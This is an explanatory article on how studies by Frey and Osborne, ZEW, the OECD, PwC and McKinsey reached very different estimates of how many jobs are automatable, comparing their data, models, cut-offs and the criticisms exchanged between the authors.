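# The ZEW estimate that 9% of jobs are automatable, and the dispute over job-loss forecasts

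## How one set of expert judgements gave both 47% and 9%

Estimates of job automation try to measure what share of existing jobs machines could do. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, gave the best-known estimate, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) put the US figure at 9%. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, wrote it for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

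Both figures rest on the same yes-or-no judgements about 70 occupations, which Frey and Osborne made with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford. ZEW's economists took the scores that Frey and Osborne had derived from these judgements and related them to survey answers from individual workers, without collecting new judgements about what machines can do. (The OECD's own later estimate of 14% is also based on the original judgements.) A mistake in the judgements would therefore affect both the 47% and the 9%, and the gap between them must come from the data and the statistics.

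Automatability here means the estimated probability that machines could technically do a job. It does not measure whether or when anyone will use them to do it. A job is at high risk if its automatability is about 70% or higher, a cut-off that Frey and Osborne chose and ZEW kept.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Labour economists had mostly assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning and mobile robots had removed this limit. They argued that, given enough data, machines could do almost any task except those that still posed one of three engineering bottlenecks. The first is perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room. The second is creative intelligence, the ability to come up with ideas that are both new and valuable. The third is social intelligence, which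 people need for negotiating, persuading and caring.

Frey and Osborne used data from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation involves. The 2010 version listed 903 occupations. They merged some to fit the official employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment.

They then read the descriptions of 70 of these occupations. For each, they asked whether, with big data available, someone could specify the tasks well enough for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

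Frey and Osborne used a model for the other 632 occupations. They picked nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces; originality and knowledge of the fine arts; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. O\*NET records work in cramped spaces by frequency, while the other eight variables measure the level of ability an occupation demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges at speed is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

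From the 70 labelled occupations the model learns which values of the nine variables go with a 1 and which with a 0. It gives every occupation a hidden score *s* and turns that into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score of zero means 50%, large positive scores approach 100%, and large negative scores approach 0%. In ordinary logistic regression, *s* is a weighted sum of the variables. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, a more flexible method in which one variable can matter only when another is high. To check it, they trained the model on a random half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and did this a hundred times. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894 and logistic regression 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect match.

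This is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern in the nine variables, but not that they are right, because the test compares the model only with the labels themselves. As Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) point out in *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, an occupation's score is, strictly, the probability that the experts would have called it automatable at the workshop. Some scores also look odd. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, noticed that compensation and benefits managers scored 96%. Their own estimate for the occupation, based on similar tasks in other jobs, was 9%.

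Frey and Osborne then counted the workers in each risk band. Occupations at high risk (above 70%) held 47% of US employment, those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%. Most jobs were close to one end of the scale, which is typical of a model trained on yes-or-no labels.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged much of what the 47% leaves out. They described the occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They looked only at jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. But they also wrote that one could see the probability axis as "a rough timeline", with high-risk occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a study by Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) for the German labour ministry, objected that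 this equates what machines could do with the risk that they will do it. The objection seems fair, since nothing in the method measures time.

### How ZEW got 9%

That German study was also the first to contain the 9% figure. Bonin and colleagues first applied the US scores to German occupations, which put 42% of German workers at high risk. This occupation-based approach assigns the same automatability to every worker in an occupation. They compared this with a task-based approach, which estimates each worker's automatability from the tasks that worker reports doing. The task-based approach put 12% of workers in Germany and 9% in the United States at high risk. The 2016 paper extended the exercise to 21 OECD countries.

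The workers' answers come from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in literacy and numeracy and asks how often they do various tasks at work. ZEW converted these frequencies into rough shares of working time by giving each answer a value, such as 1/30 for "less than once a month" and 1/7 for "less than once a week", and dividing each task's value by the worker's total.

Matching these answers to Frey and Osborne's scores was the hard part, because the PIAAC data gave occupations only as two-digit codes. The international classification has 43 groups at that level, while Frey and Osborne had scored 702 occupations, so a worker's code could match several scores. This hardly mattered for some groups, since the scores for teachers were all low and those for assembly workers were all high. For many groups in between, the possible scores varied widely.

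ZEW dealt with this by entering each US worker several times, once for every candidate score, and letting a statistical procedure decide how much each copy should count. The starting point is a regression:

yᵢⱼ = Σₙ βₙxᵢₙ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is candidate score *j* for worker *i*. The xᵢₙ are the worker's characteristics, numbered by *n*, such as the share of time spent presenting or the level of education. Each βₙ measures how strongly one characteristic is associated with automatability, and is the same for all workers. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is the part the characteristics don't explain. Because scores must lie between 0 and 100%, ZEW fitted the equation on a transformed scale. This makes it a fractional model, trained on values between 0 and 100%, whereas Frey and Osborne's model was trained on ones and zeros. Predictions from a fractional model tend to cluster near the average.

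In the first round all of a worker's candidates count equally. The fitted equation then yields one prediction per worker, ŷᵢ, because the characteristics are identical on every copy. ZEW compared this prediction with the candidates and gave each a new weight:

wᵢⱼ = φ(ŷᵢ − yᵢⱼ) / Σₖ φ(ŷᵢ − yᵢₖ)

φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve that peaks at zero, so candidates closer to the prediction get more weight. The denominator sums over all of the worker's candidates, numbered *k*, so that the weights add up to one. ZEW also multiplied in a second weight to account for the survey's design. It then reran the regression with the new weights, made new predictions, and repeated these steps until the weights converged. The final prediction is the worker's automatability, which was at least 70% for 9% of US workers.

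It is doubtful that the reweighting achieved much. For an invented worker with candidate scores of 95%, 60% and 10% and a prediction of 50%, the formula as printed, with the scores written as fractions, moves the weights from a third each to 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33. In 2015 Bonin and colleagues conceded that the procedure had improved the matching only to a limited extent. They attributed this to the data, in which workers in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations reported rather similar tasks, and they treated that similarity as a central finding about work. The similarity could also mean that the survey questions, or the 43 groups, are too coarse to capture the differences that matter.

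### The case from tasks

ZEW's explanation for the low figure is that people in the same occupation do different things, and that many people in high-scoring occupations do something that is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a score of 98%. Yet only 24% of these clerks, Arntz and colleagues found, do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose score was 92%, only 4% do. (These two percentages come from a smaller US survey with finer occupation codes, and illustrate the argument without entering into the 9%.)

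Historical evidence offers some support. In their 2019 chapter, Arntz and colleagues cite work by the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener on Germany between 1979 and 1999, when routine mental tasks declined steeply. Nearly all of that decline came from people in the same occupations spending their time differently, and less than 1% came from shrinking occupations.

It is less clear whether contact with other people protects a job. Frey and Osborne had already considered cashiers and telemarketers, and thought that their work involves interaction but does not necessarily require much social intelligence. In ZEW's regression, time spent influencing people, training them or giving presentations is associated with lower automatability, but time spent selling or exchanging information is associated with higher automatability. So is time spent using the fingers and hands, although Frey and Osborne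 counted dexterity among the bottlenecks to automation.

The share of jobs at high risk averages 9% across the 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria, Germany and Spain. ZEW applied the relationships it had estimated from US workers to every country, so two people with the same tasks and traits get the same score wherever they live. The mix of industries and occupations explains little of the variation between countries, and education explains more. Austria has a larger share of workers with low or medium qualifications than the United States, which adds 5.5 percentage points to its figure, but Austrians report tasks that are less automatable than those of Americans with the same education, which subtracts 2.2 points. Countries that invest more in information technology also tend to have lower shares of jobs at high risk, perhaps because they have already automated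 what they could.

Within countries, the risk falls on people with little schooling and low pay. In the United States, 44% of workers with only lower secondary education are at high risk, compared with 1% or less of university graduates. However, the model uses education and income as inputs, so these figures do not show that differences in tasks alone produce this pattern.

### Why 9% is not a forecast of job losses

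Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own figure as a prediction of unemployment, and gave three reasons.

The figure is based on what experts thought machines could do, and experts tend to overestimate this. Firms will adopt a working machine only if it costs less than the worker, they can find people to run it, and the law and customers accept it. In a 2015 ZEW survey, only 18% of German firms were familiar with "Industrie 4.0", the government's initiative for networked manufacturing, and 4% had started such a project or were about to.

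Workers can also change what they do. The 2019 chapter gives the example of cash machines, which took over some of US bank tellers' work. The number of tellers still rose, because they became more valuable for the remaining tasks, such as looking after small business customers.

Finally, the estimate covers only existing jobs, while new technology creates others. Workers are needed to build the machines, and lower prices and higher incomes raise demand elsewhere. Gregory, Zierahn and a co-author estimated that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. This is the weakest of the three points as a guide to the future, because the evidence concerns computers that replaced routine tasks, and Frey and Osborne's main argument was that newer machines are no longer confined to those.

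All three reasons suggest losses below 9%. But the labels record what Frey and Osborne thought the best equipment could do in 2013, and neither study allows for later improvements in machines, so losses could be higher than these reasons suggest.

ZEW's economists thought mass unemployment was unlikely, but they expected people with few qualifications to bear most of the burden of adjusting and doubted that retraining would be easy for them.

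### From 38% to 9%

The 47% and 9% estimates come from studies that differ in several ways. Frey and Osborne used O\*NET's descriptions of occupations, nine variables and a binary model. ZEW used workers' own answers, several dozen variables and a fractional model. ZEW also scored individuals instead of occupations, and only this difference bears on its claim about tasks.

A short follow-up isolated that difference. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the risk of automation*, kept their survey data and their estimated model, but replaced each worker's tasks with the median values for the occupation, as if everyone in it did the same job. On that basis 38% of US workers were at high risk. With each worker's own tasks put back, the share fell to 9%. (The average automatability of US jobs in the 2016 paper also happens to be 38%, but that is a different quantity.)

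The model that gives 38% still treats all workers in an occupation as alike, just as Frey and Osborne did, so differences between those workers cannot explain the nine-point drop from 47%. That drop comes from the change of data and method, so the comparison has to start at 38%. ZEW attributes the remaining 29 points, about three quarters of the gap between 47% and 9%, to tasks.

ZEW says the drop is so large because workers specialise. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) write of "non-automatable niches" within a profession in their essay for a general audience, *No need for automation angst but automation policies*. In an office of five clerks, for example, each might spend some time on a different hard task, such as training newcomers, giving presentations or planning the others' work. The median time spent on each of these tasks is zero, so a clerk put together from the medians does none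 of them and gets a high score, although each real clerk does one and gets a lower score.

The example supports ZEW's point that a typical job description can miss much of what people do. It also suggests that the 38% is partly due to the choice of the median. A clerk built from averages would do a little of each hard task and score much closer to real clerks. Frey and Osborne rejected ZEW's explanation in a 2018 reply, and the accountancy firm PwC tested it by rerunning the calculation.

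## Whether differences in tasks explain the gap

Frey and Osborne did not accept that differences between workers' tasks could turn 47% into 9%. Their reply to ZEW and a newer OECD study, *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), pointed out that farming employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Compared with that decline, they found 47% unremarkable, and ZEW's 9% and the OECD's 14% "extremely low". The decline of farming shows that a large share of jobs can disappear over a century, but it is little help in estimating how many jobs the machines of 2013 could do, which all three studies tried to do. Frey and Osborne's objections to ZEW's model are more useful.

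### Sex, schooling and pay as inputs

ZEW's model uses sex, age, education and income as well as tasks. According to Osborne and Frey, this implies that a female taxi driver with a PhD would be less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, and that an accountant would become safer by earning more. In 2013 they had also found that people in automatable jobs tend to have less education and lower pay, but this was a result of their analysis, whereas ZEW used education and income as inputs.

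The coefficients that Arntz and colleagues published show how much worker characteristics and tasks affect the estimate. For a worker whose automatability would otherwise be 50%, being a woman instead of a man lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. A university-level education instead of a low one lowers it by about 12 points, or by about 23 if the job also requires that education. A high income lowers it by about 7 points. Spending 6% of the time influencing people, instead of the average 3%, lowers it by about 3 points, although the model has 25 such task variables and their effects add up.

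The objection about sex is right in principle but makes almost no difference. The objection about education is serious, though ZEW's choice has some justification. Two accountants who give the same survey answers may do work of very different difficulty, and their schooling may indicate which does the harder work. Worker traits also cannot explain the fall from 38% to 9% in ZEW's follow-up study, because ZEW changed only the tasks between the two calculations.

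### Drivers, cashiers and tractors

Osborne and Frey conceded that their method ignores differences within occupations, and that data on individuals has merits. But they thought these differences were minor, because a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. They found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks vary much, and even harder to believe that such variation could explain a gap as wide as the one between 14% and 47%.

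They offered no data for this and picked occupations that suit their case. The clerks and salespeople in ZEW's examples probably differ more than cashiers do. Arntz and colleagues also cite the economists David Autor and Michael Handel, who found that tasks vary considerably within occupations. But ZEW measured tasks by workers' own answers. Two people who do the same work may describe it differently, so some of the measured variation is likely to be noise.

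Osborne and Frey raised another objection that is harder for ZEW to meet. They suggested that even if tasks do vary, firms might simplify them to take advantage of a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using the tractor. Similarly, the firm in ZEW's imagined office of five clerks could give all the hard tasks to one clerk and automate the rest of the work. Four of the jobs could then go, but ZEW's method would give all five clerks low scores because it takes the present division of work as given.

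Reorganising work can also protect jobs, as it did for US bank tellers. Neither ZEW's scores nor Frey and Osborne's account for either effect.

### PwC's re-run

A year before this reply, PwC tested ZEW's model on ZEW's data. In *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), the firm combined the US survey answers with Frey and Osborne's scores, followed ZEW's procedure and obtained the same distribution of automatability, with most workers in the middle and few above 70%.

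PwC then reran the procedure with three different sets of predictors. As the set grew and the model's performance improved, the hump in the middle of the distribution flattened, its shape moved towards the two peaks of the occupation-based approach, and the share of jobs at high risk rose. PwC concluded that the low share was an "artefact" of ZEW's model. PwC's annex shows the curves but not the predictors in each set or the performance scores, so outsiders cannot judge how much the model improved.

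For its own estimate, PwC kept ZEW's procedure only for matching workers to occupation scores, and built a new algorithm to make the predictions. It calls this algorithm a classifier, a term that usually means a model trained on categories such as yes and no. If that is what PwC used, the choice would by itself have pushed predictions towards the ends of the scale. The resulting shares at high risk were three to four times ZEW's:

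| Country | PwC | Arntz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 9% |
| Germany | 35% | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 10% |
| Japan | 21% | 7% |

PwC's 38% for the United States is unrelated to the 38% in ZEW's follow-up study. The two models also rank Germany and the United States in opposite orders, with Germany higher in ZEW's. PwC thought its results gave "some support" to the idea that looking at tasks lowers the estimate, because 38% is less than 47%, but it thought ZEW had greatly exaggerated the effect.

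PwC's figures are open to the same objection about worker traits. In Britain, retail and health care divide working time similarly among six broad kinds of task, with shares that differ by at most four percentage points. Yet PwC put 44% of retail jobs at high risk and only 17% of those in health and social work, and attributed the difference mainly to education. Education also helps to explain why it put 61% of finance jobs at high risk in the United States and 32% in Britain. This makes PwC's numbers less convincing as a measure of what machines can do, but it also shows that including worker traits does not have to produce a figure as low as 9%.

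PwC later extended the model to more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. The larger sample makes comparisons between industries and groups of workers more reliable, but it adds no new evidence about what machines can do, because the model still depends on the same labels. PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (2018) multiplied the 30% estimate for Britain by two thirds to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers. This gave a forecast that 20% of existing jobs, or about 7 million, would be displaced over 20 years. PwC expected AI to create about as many jobs. The factor of two thirds was a judgement, and PwC acknowledged that the right number was uncertain.

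### How weak predictions empty the high-risk group

An invented example shows why the high-risk share can depend so much on the quality of the model. Suppose there are ten jobs, of which five have an automatability of 95% and five of 5%. The average is 50%, and half of the jobs are at high risk. A model has to predict these scores from survey answers that are only loosely related to them, so it plays safe and stays close to the average:

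prediction = average + *k* × (score − average)

Here *k* is the share of each score's distance from the average that remains in the prediction. If *k* is 0.4, the 95% becomes 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 68%, and the 5% becomes 32%. No job reaches 70%, so the high-risk share is zero. If *k* is 0.5, the predictions are 72.5% and 27.5%, and half of the jobs are at high risk again. The high-risk share can therefore rise from zero to half because the model predicts slightly better, even if the jobs are the same.

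The average automatability in ZEW's US results is 38%, so its fractional model counts a worker as high risk only if the prediction is at least 32 points above the average. If the survey answers are a poor guide to the scores, few predictions will be that high, even if each is the best one possible from the answers, because predictions always vary less than the scores themselves. Counting the predictions above a high cut-off therefore tends to give too low a share of high-risk workers.

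The weak model's high-risk share is too low as a count of the scores the model was trained on. But those scores belong to occupations, and ZEW argues that they are wrong for many of the workers in them. Suppose the five jobs scored at 95% all belong to one occupation, but only one of the five workers does purely automatable work, and the true figure for the other four is 60%. The correct high-risk share is then one job in ten. A model that reproduces the occupation's score perfectly gives five in ten, while the weak model with *k* = 0.4 gives zero, which is closer to the correct share despite the model's worse fit.

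Nobody has observed the automatability of individual jobs, so there is no way to check which of the two situations is closer to reality. PwC's re-run is good evidence that the 9% depends on how well the model fits, but it is not evidence that 38% is right. A model trained on occupation scores will approach the occupation-based result as its fit improves, whether or not that result is correct.

### The same experts, two models

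To isolate the effect of the choice of model, Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, compared a binary and a fractional model using a single survey of experts. In the winter of 2017–18, they surveyed 35 people, 21 of them specialists in machine learning and AI and 14 from Austrian companies. They asked whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of each of Austria's 100 most common occupations "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". This is a less demanding test than the one Frey and Osborne used, which was whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, so the two studies' percentages measure different things.

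They linked the answers to PIAAC data. Only the German sample had detailed enough occupation codes, so they estimated the models on German workers and applied them to Austrians. The binary model used the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, labelled yes or no. The fractional model used all the occupations, each with the share of experts who answered yes. The binary model put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk, and the fractional model put 12%.

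Both models ranked broad occupational groups in nearly the same order of exposure to technology, with clerical workers highest and professionals near the bottom. They differed in how many workers scored above 70%.

Stephany and Lorenz concluded that the choice of model, and not differences in tasks, was the main reason why earlier studies disagreed. The published version of the paper is more cautious. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, added ZEW's comparison between median and individual tasks, and also varied how much agreement among the experts a yes-or-no label required:

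| Model | Austrian workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| Binary, at least 90% of experts agree | 57% |
| Binary, at least 75% agree | 45% |
| Binary, at least 50% agree | 24% |
| Fractional, same tasks for everyone in an occupation | 20% |
| Fractional, each worker's own tasks | 12% |

Using each worker's own tasks lowers the share from 20% to 12%. ZEW also found a drop, but its drop for the United States was 29 points, compared with 8 here. The labels and the country are different, so this does not refute ZEW's figure, but it suggests that the effect of tasks can vary a lot between datasets.

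The binary model's share falls from 45% to 24% when a simple majority of experts is enough to label an occupation, which brings in the occupations on which they were divided. This drop accounts for 21 of the 33 percentage points between 45% and 12%. Much of the apparent effect of model type therefore seems to come from training the binary model only on clear cases. Frey and Osborne also labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, so their 47% may be too high for the same reason.

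The two versions of the Austrian paper reach different conclusions about which model fits better. In 2021 Stephany and Lorenz favoured the binary model. The only measure of fit they gave for both models was the Akaike information criterion, which can't meaningfully compare models trained on different outcomes and different numbers of workers, as these were. In 2023 Lorenz and colleagues tested the models on data held back from training. The correlation between predictions and expert opinion was 0.68 for the fractional model and slightly above 0.6 for the binary one, and they concluded that lower shares were "more plausible". This is a better test, but the binary model was still predicting yes-or-no labels while the fractional model was predicting average opinions. Both tests also concern opinions about occupations, so they don't show how well either model does for individual jobs.

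### What a better fit can show

Frey and Osborne argued that the only reasonable way to settle the matter is to test how well each model predicts labels it has not seen, since their labels are the only direct evidence on automatability in any of these studies. They used the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. (The 0.894 for their own model is an AUC.) On this measure, their model did better than the OECD's linear model. They did not make the comparison for ZEW's model.

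The AUC does not measure how many jobs are at high risk, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example, the original scores of 95% and 5% put the ten jobs in the same order as predictions of 72.5% and 27.5%, or of 68% and 32%. All three sets therefore have the same AUC, but half the jobs are at high risk in the first two sets and none are in the third. A higher AUC is a reason to trust Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations over the OECD's.

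Osborne and Frey also argued that their scores cluster near 0 and 100% because the model is confident, and that its success in predicting labels withheld from training justifies this confidence. But those labels also came from the occupations they had felt surest about, so the test provides little evidence of the model's accuracy on harder cases.

Osborne and Frey did not always treat the experts' labels as the standard. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model classified them as automatable. Osborne and Frey considered the model "proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016, although by their own test this disagreement counts as an error. One chain is also weak evidence about a whole occupation. Only 18% of the experts in the Austrian survey thought that technology would take over much of waiters' work within ten years.

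Some of their remarks on the OECD study also apply to ZEW. They noted that the OECD had left out demographic variables, and thought this might be why its figure was higher than ZEW's. They also pointed out that the median job in the OECD study had an automatability of 48%, which makes jobs look less safe than the headline figure of 14% suggests. ZEW's 9% can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out jobs that score below 70% but still have a substantial score. Because the OECD reported its results only for broad groups of occupations, they suspected that two or three occupations might account for much of the 14%. They asked the OECD to publish how many workers in each occupation were at high risk.

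ZEW's economists do not appear to have answered these criticisms directly. Ten days after the reply, Arnold and colleagues repeated the comparison of 38% with 9% without mentioning the criticisms. In 2019 Arntz and colleagues still called many estimates "severely upward biased", for the same reasons as before.

Osborne and Frey also wanted ZEW and the OECD to share their data as openly as they had shared their own. ZEW had published its method in enough detail for PwC to reproduce the result, and the web page for Arntz and colleagues' follow-up study offers a file of US automation potentials by occupation. Others can use that file to compare ZEW's scores with Frey and Osborne's. To test the claim about tasks, they would also need the scores of individual workers within each occupation and an independent judgement of which of those workers' jobs machines could do.

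## The OECD's 14%, McKinsey's figures and the headlines

Two years after ZEW's paper, *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) put 14% of jobs in 32 OECD countries at high risk of automation. Like ZEW's paper, it relied on existing judgements about what machines can do, but it used them differently to calculate its estimate.

### Back to the original labels

The ZEW researchers knew only which of 43 broad occupational groups each worker belonged to, and had to guess the worker's score from that. Canada's PIAAC sample has four-digit occupation codes, which distinguish 436 groups in the international classification. Nedelkoska and Quintini could therefore identify Canadians in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand, and give each of these workers the original 1 or 0.

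They then chose the survey questions closest to the bottleneck tasks, such as how often people solve problems, teach, or advise and influence others. They left out sex, education and pay. They used a logistic regression to estimate how strongly each task was associated with a 1 or a 0, then applied the resulting Canadian weights to workers in every country to calculate how automatable their jobs were.

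PIAAC has no questions about caring for others, which Frey and Osborne had counted among the bottlenecks to automation, so the care that nurses and childcare workers give does not lower their risk scores. This may be why Quintini warned of a "potential over-estimate at low end" in a later slide presentation, *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019).

Besides the 14% of jobs at high risk, another 32% had an automatability between 50% and 70%, and the median job's was 48%. The high-risk share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. The World Economic Forum's *Here are the countries safest from a robot job revolution* (2018) lists Slovenia (25%) and Greece (23%) as the next highest after Slovakia.

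Nedelkoska and Quintini considered their estimate better than earlier international ones because it used finer occupation codes and the experts' own bottlenecks, and so stayed closer to the original assessment. Either these changes or, as Osborne and Frey suggested, the lack of demographic variables might explain why their estimate was higher than ZEW's. For the United States, however, the two estimates hardly differ. ZEW's was 9%, and the new one was 10% according to an MIT Technology Review item reprinted in Christian's *Only 14 percent of the world has to worry about robots* (2018). The studies differ much more in how widely their estimates vary between countries, since ZEW's were all 12% or lower. They also cover different countries. Greece and Slovenia, for example, joined PIAAC only in its second round, too late for ZEW's paper.

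The OECD's 14% came from a binary model, so such models do not always give a high figure. Nedelkoska and Quintini trained their model on labels of 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable), as Frey and Osborne had, yet many of its predictions fall in the middle of the scale. Predictions gather near 0 and 100% only if the inputs separate the two groups well. O\*NET's descriptions of whole occupations do this better than an individual worker's survey answers.

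Lippolis (2019) raises an objection that helps to explain why in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*. The experts labelled whole occupations, and nobody knows whether they would have given the same label to every job with that title. Suppose a clerk in an occupation labelled 1 spends much of the week training newcomers. The clerk still counts as a 1, so the model may underestimate the protection that training people offers. Mismatches like this weaken the model's predictions and so lower the high-risk share, as they do in ZEW's study.

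Lippolis also objected that logistic regression misses interactions between bottlenecks, which Frey and Osborne had chosen a more flexible model to capture. Another objection was that Nedelkoska and Quintini justified using Canadian weights for other countries by comparing only their signs and statistical significance, not their sizes, with those of ZEW's American weights.

The labels are the larger worry. As Lippolis points out, Frey and Osborne wrote little about who the experts were or how far they agreed, and labelling only the occupations they felt sure about does not rule out bias. The economist Alan Blinder was more careful when he ranked US occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. His ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with one by a team at Harvard Business School, 0.38 with one by a human resources professional, and only 0.16 with one built from objective data.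 Frey and Osborne reported no comparable check, so it is hard to say how much the labels would differ if another group had made them.

### Who is at risk, and where

The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) reports that the risk of automation falls steadily as education and hourly pay rise, and that workers whose jobs are 10% more automatable earn 4.3% less per hour. This pattern is more convincing in the OECD study than in ZEW's because it comes only from the tasks that people report. The OECD study also found that teenagers' jobs had the highest risk of any age group, with a second, lower peak among older workers.

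Nedelkoska and Quintini concluded that AI was putting more low-skilled jobs at risk than earlier waves of technology had, and that their results did not support the idea that it would start to threaten highly skilled occupations. This conclusion depends heavily on the bottlenecks. A model that assumes machines are bad at original thinking and persuasion will classify professionals as safe. They acknowledged this weakness and warned that machines were improving very rapidly in cognitive intelligence and in perception and manipulation.

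Quintini calculates that the mix of industries explains about 30% of the differences between countries, and differences in tasks within the same industry explain the other 70%. South Korea has 30% of its jobs in manufacturing and Canada 22%, yet Korean jobs are on average harder to automate. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* offered two possible reasons. Korean employers may have become better at combining routine and social tasks in one job, or they may already have automated the easy jobs. In the second case, a low score would partly reflect jobs that have already gone.

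Research by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, also found that about 14% of adult workers in the EU were at very high risk of automation. The paper, Pouliakas's *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018), used a separate survey of European employees with detailed job descriptions, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on PIAAC's questions. But it built on the same method as Frey and Osborne, ZEW and the OECD, so it is not independent support for the judgements underlying that method.

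### McKinsey's shares of work

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, separately assessed which work activities machines can do. *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a McKinsey presentation, shows how the institute split about 800 occupations into 2,000 activities, such as a retail salesperson greeting customers.

McKinsey rated each activity on a four-point scale for each of 18 capabilities, such as fine motor skills, navigation and sensing other people's emotions. An algorithm made the ratings by matching keywords, with some corrections by hand. From these ratings, McKinsey estimated in 2017 that existing technology could do about 46% of the work in the United States, measured by time.

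McKinsey's figure measures the share of working time that could be automated, while Frey and Osborne's 47% rests on whether all of a job's tasks could be, so one doesn't confirm the other. If ten workers each spend half their time on tasks a machine could do, McKinsey's measure gives 50%, but none of the ten jobs is automatable by Frey and Osborne's test. McKinsey estimated that machines could take over fewer than 5% of occupations entirely, but could do at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. Its November 2025 report, *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated that existing technology could automate about 57% of US working hours.

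McKinsey modelled four stages for each capability to estimate when possible automation would actually happen. Machines must first reach the required level. Someone must then turn the technology into a product, which must become cheaper than the workers, and firms must adopt it. McKinsey based the timing of these stages on surveys, past examples and current trends. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2017) combined such scenarios with estimates of new demand for labour up to 2030.

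In McKinsey's middle scenario, automation displaces 400 million workers worldwide by 2030, or 15% of the workforce. Its researchers explained in Quartz's *Companies should help you retrain when you're automated out of a job* that the estimates range from almost nobody to 800 million. They also expected many new jobs, and thought 3% to 14% of the world's workers might have to switch occupational categories.

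McKinsey estimated the number of "displaced" workers by assuming that an occupation loses jobs in proportion to the share of its activities that machines take over. If machines take over a tenth of the work of ten people, McKinsey counts one displaced worker, even if all ten stay and do something else with the time. The 800 million is therefore an amount of work expressed as jobs, and the number of people who lose a job could be much lower.

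Lippolis considered McKinsey's attempt the most ambitious and comprehensive he reviewed, but found that it relied on many partly arbitrary assumptions and that McKinsey had disclosed too little for outsiders to check them. McKinsey's range, from nearly zero to 800 million, suggests that the result depends largely on how fast adoption is assumed to be.

A simpler calculation by the World Bank, in its *World Development Report 2016*, makes the role of such assumptions easier to see. The Bank started from Frey and Osborne's scores, which put 61% of jobs in Bolivia at risk, and assumed that rich countries would need 30 years to automate all such jobs and Bolivia another 18.57. It then reported an adjusted figure of 38%. The Bank's background paper did not explain the step, but Lippolis found arithmetic that reproduces it:

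61% × 30 / (30 + 18.57) ≈ 38%

This would be the share automated after 30 years if progress were steady. If the period for the rich countries is 20 years instead of 30, the share is 32% after 20 years. Lippolis found no basis for the 30 years in Frey and Osborne's paper, which mentions one or two decades.

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Study | What it counts | Cut-off | Period | Result |
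|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US jobs, scored by occupation | 70% | Unspecified, "perhaps a decade or two" | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Jobs in 21 countries, scored by worker | 70% | None | 9% |
| PwC | US jobs, scored by worker | 70% | By the early 2030s | 38% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Jobs in 32 countries, scored by worker | 70% | None | 14% |
| Pouliakas | Adult employees in the EU | "Very high" risk | None | About 14% |
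| McKinsey, technical potential | US working time | None | Technology of 2017 | About 46% |
| Manyika and colleagues | Displaced work worldwide, expressed as workers | None | By 2030 | Almost none to 800 million |

### One study, several headlines

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from Nedelkoska and Quintini's paper within days of each other. On 3 April 2018, Robotics and Automation News ran the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*, which presented a technical possibility as a certainty. But the article quoted Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, who said the estimates were subject to "considerable uncertainty".

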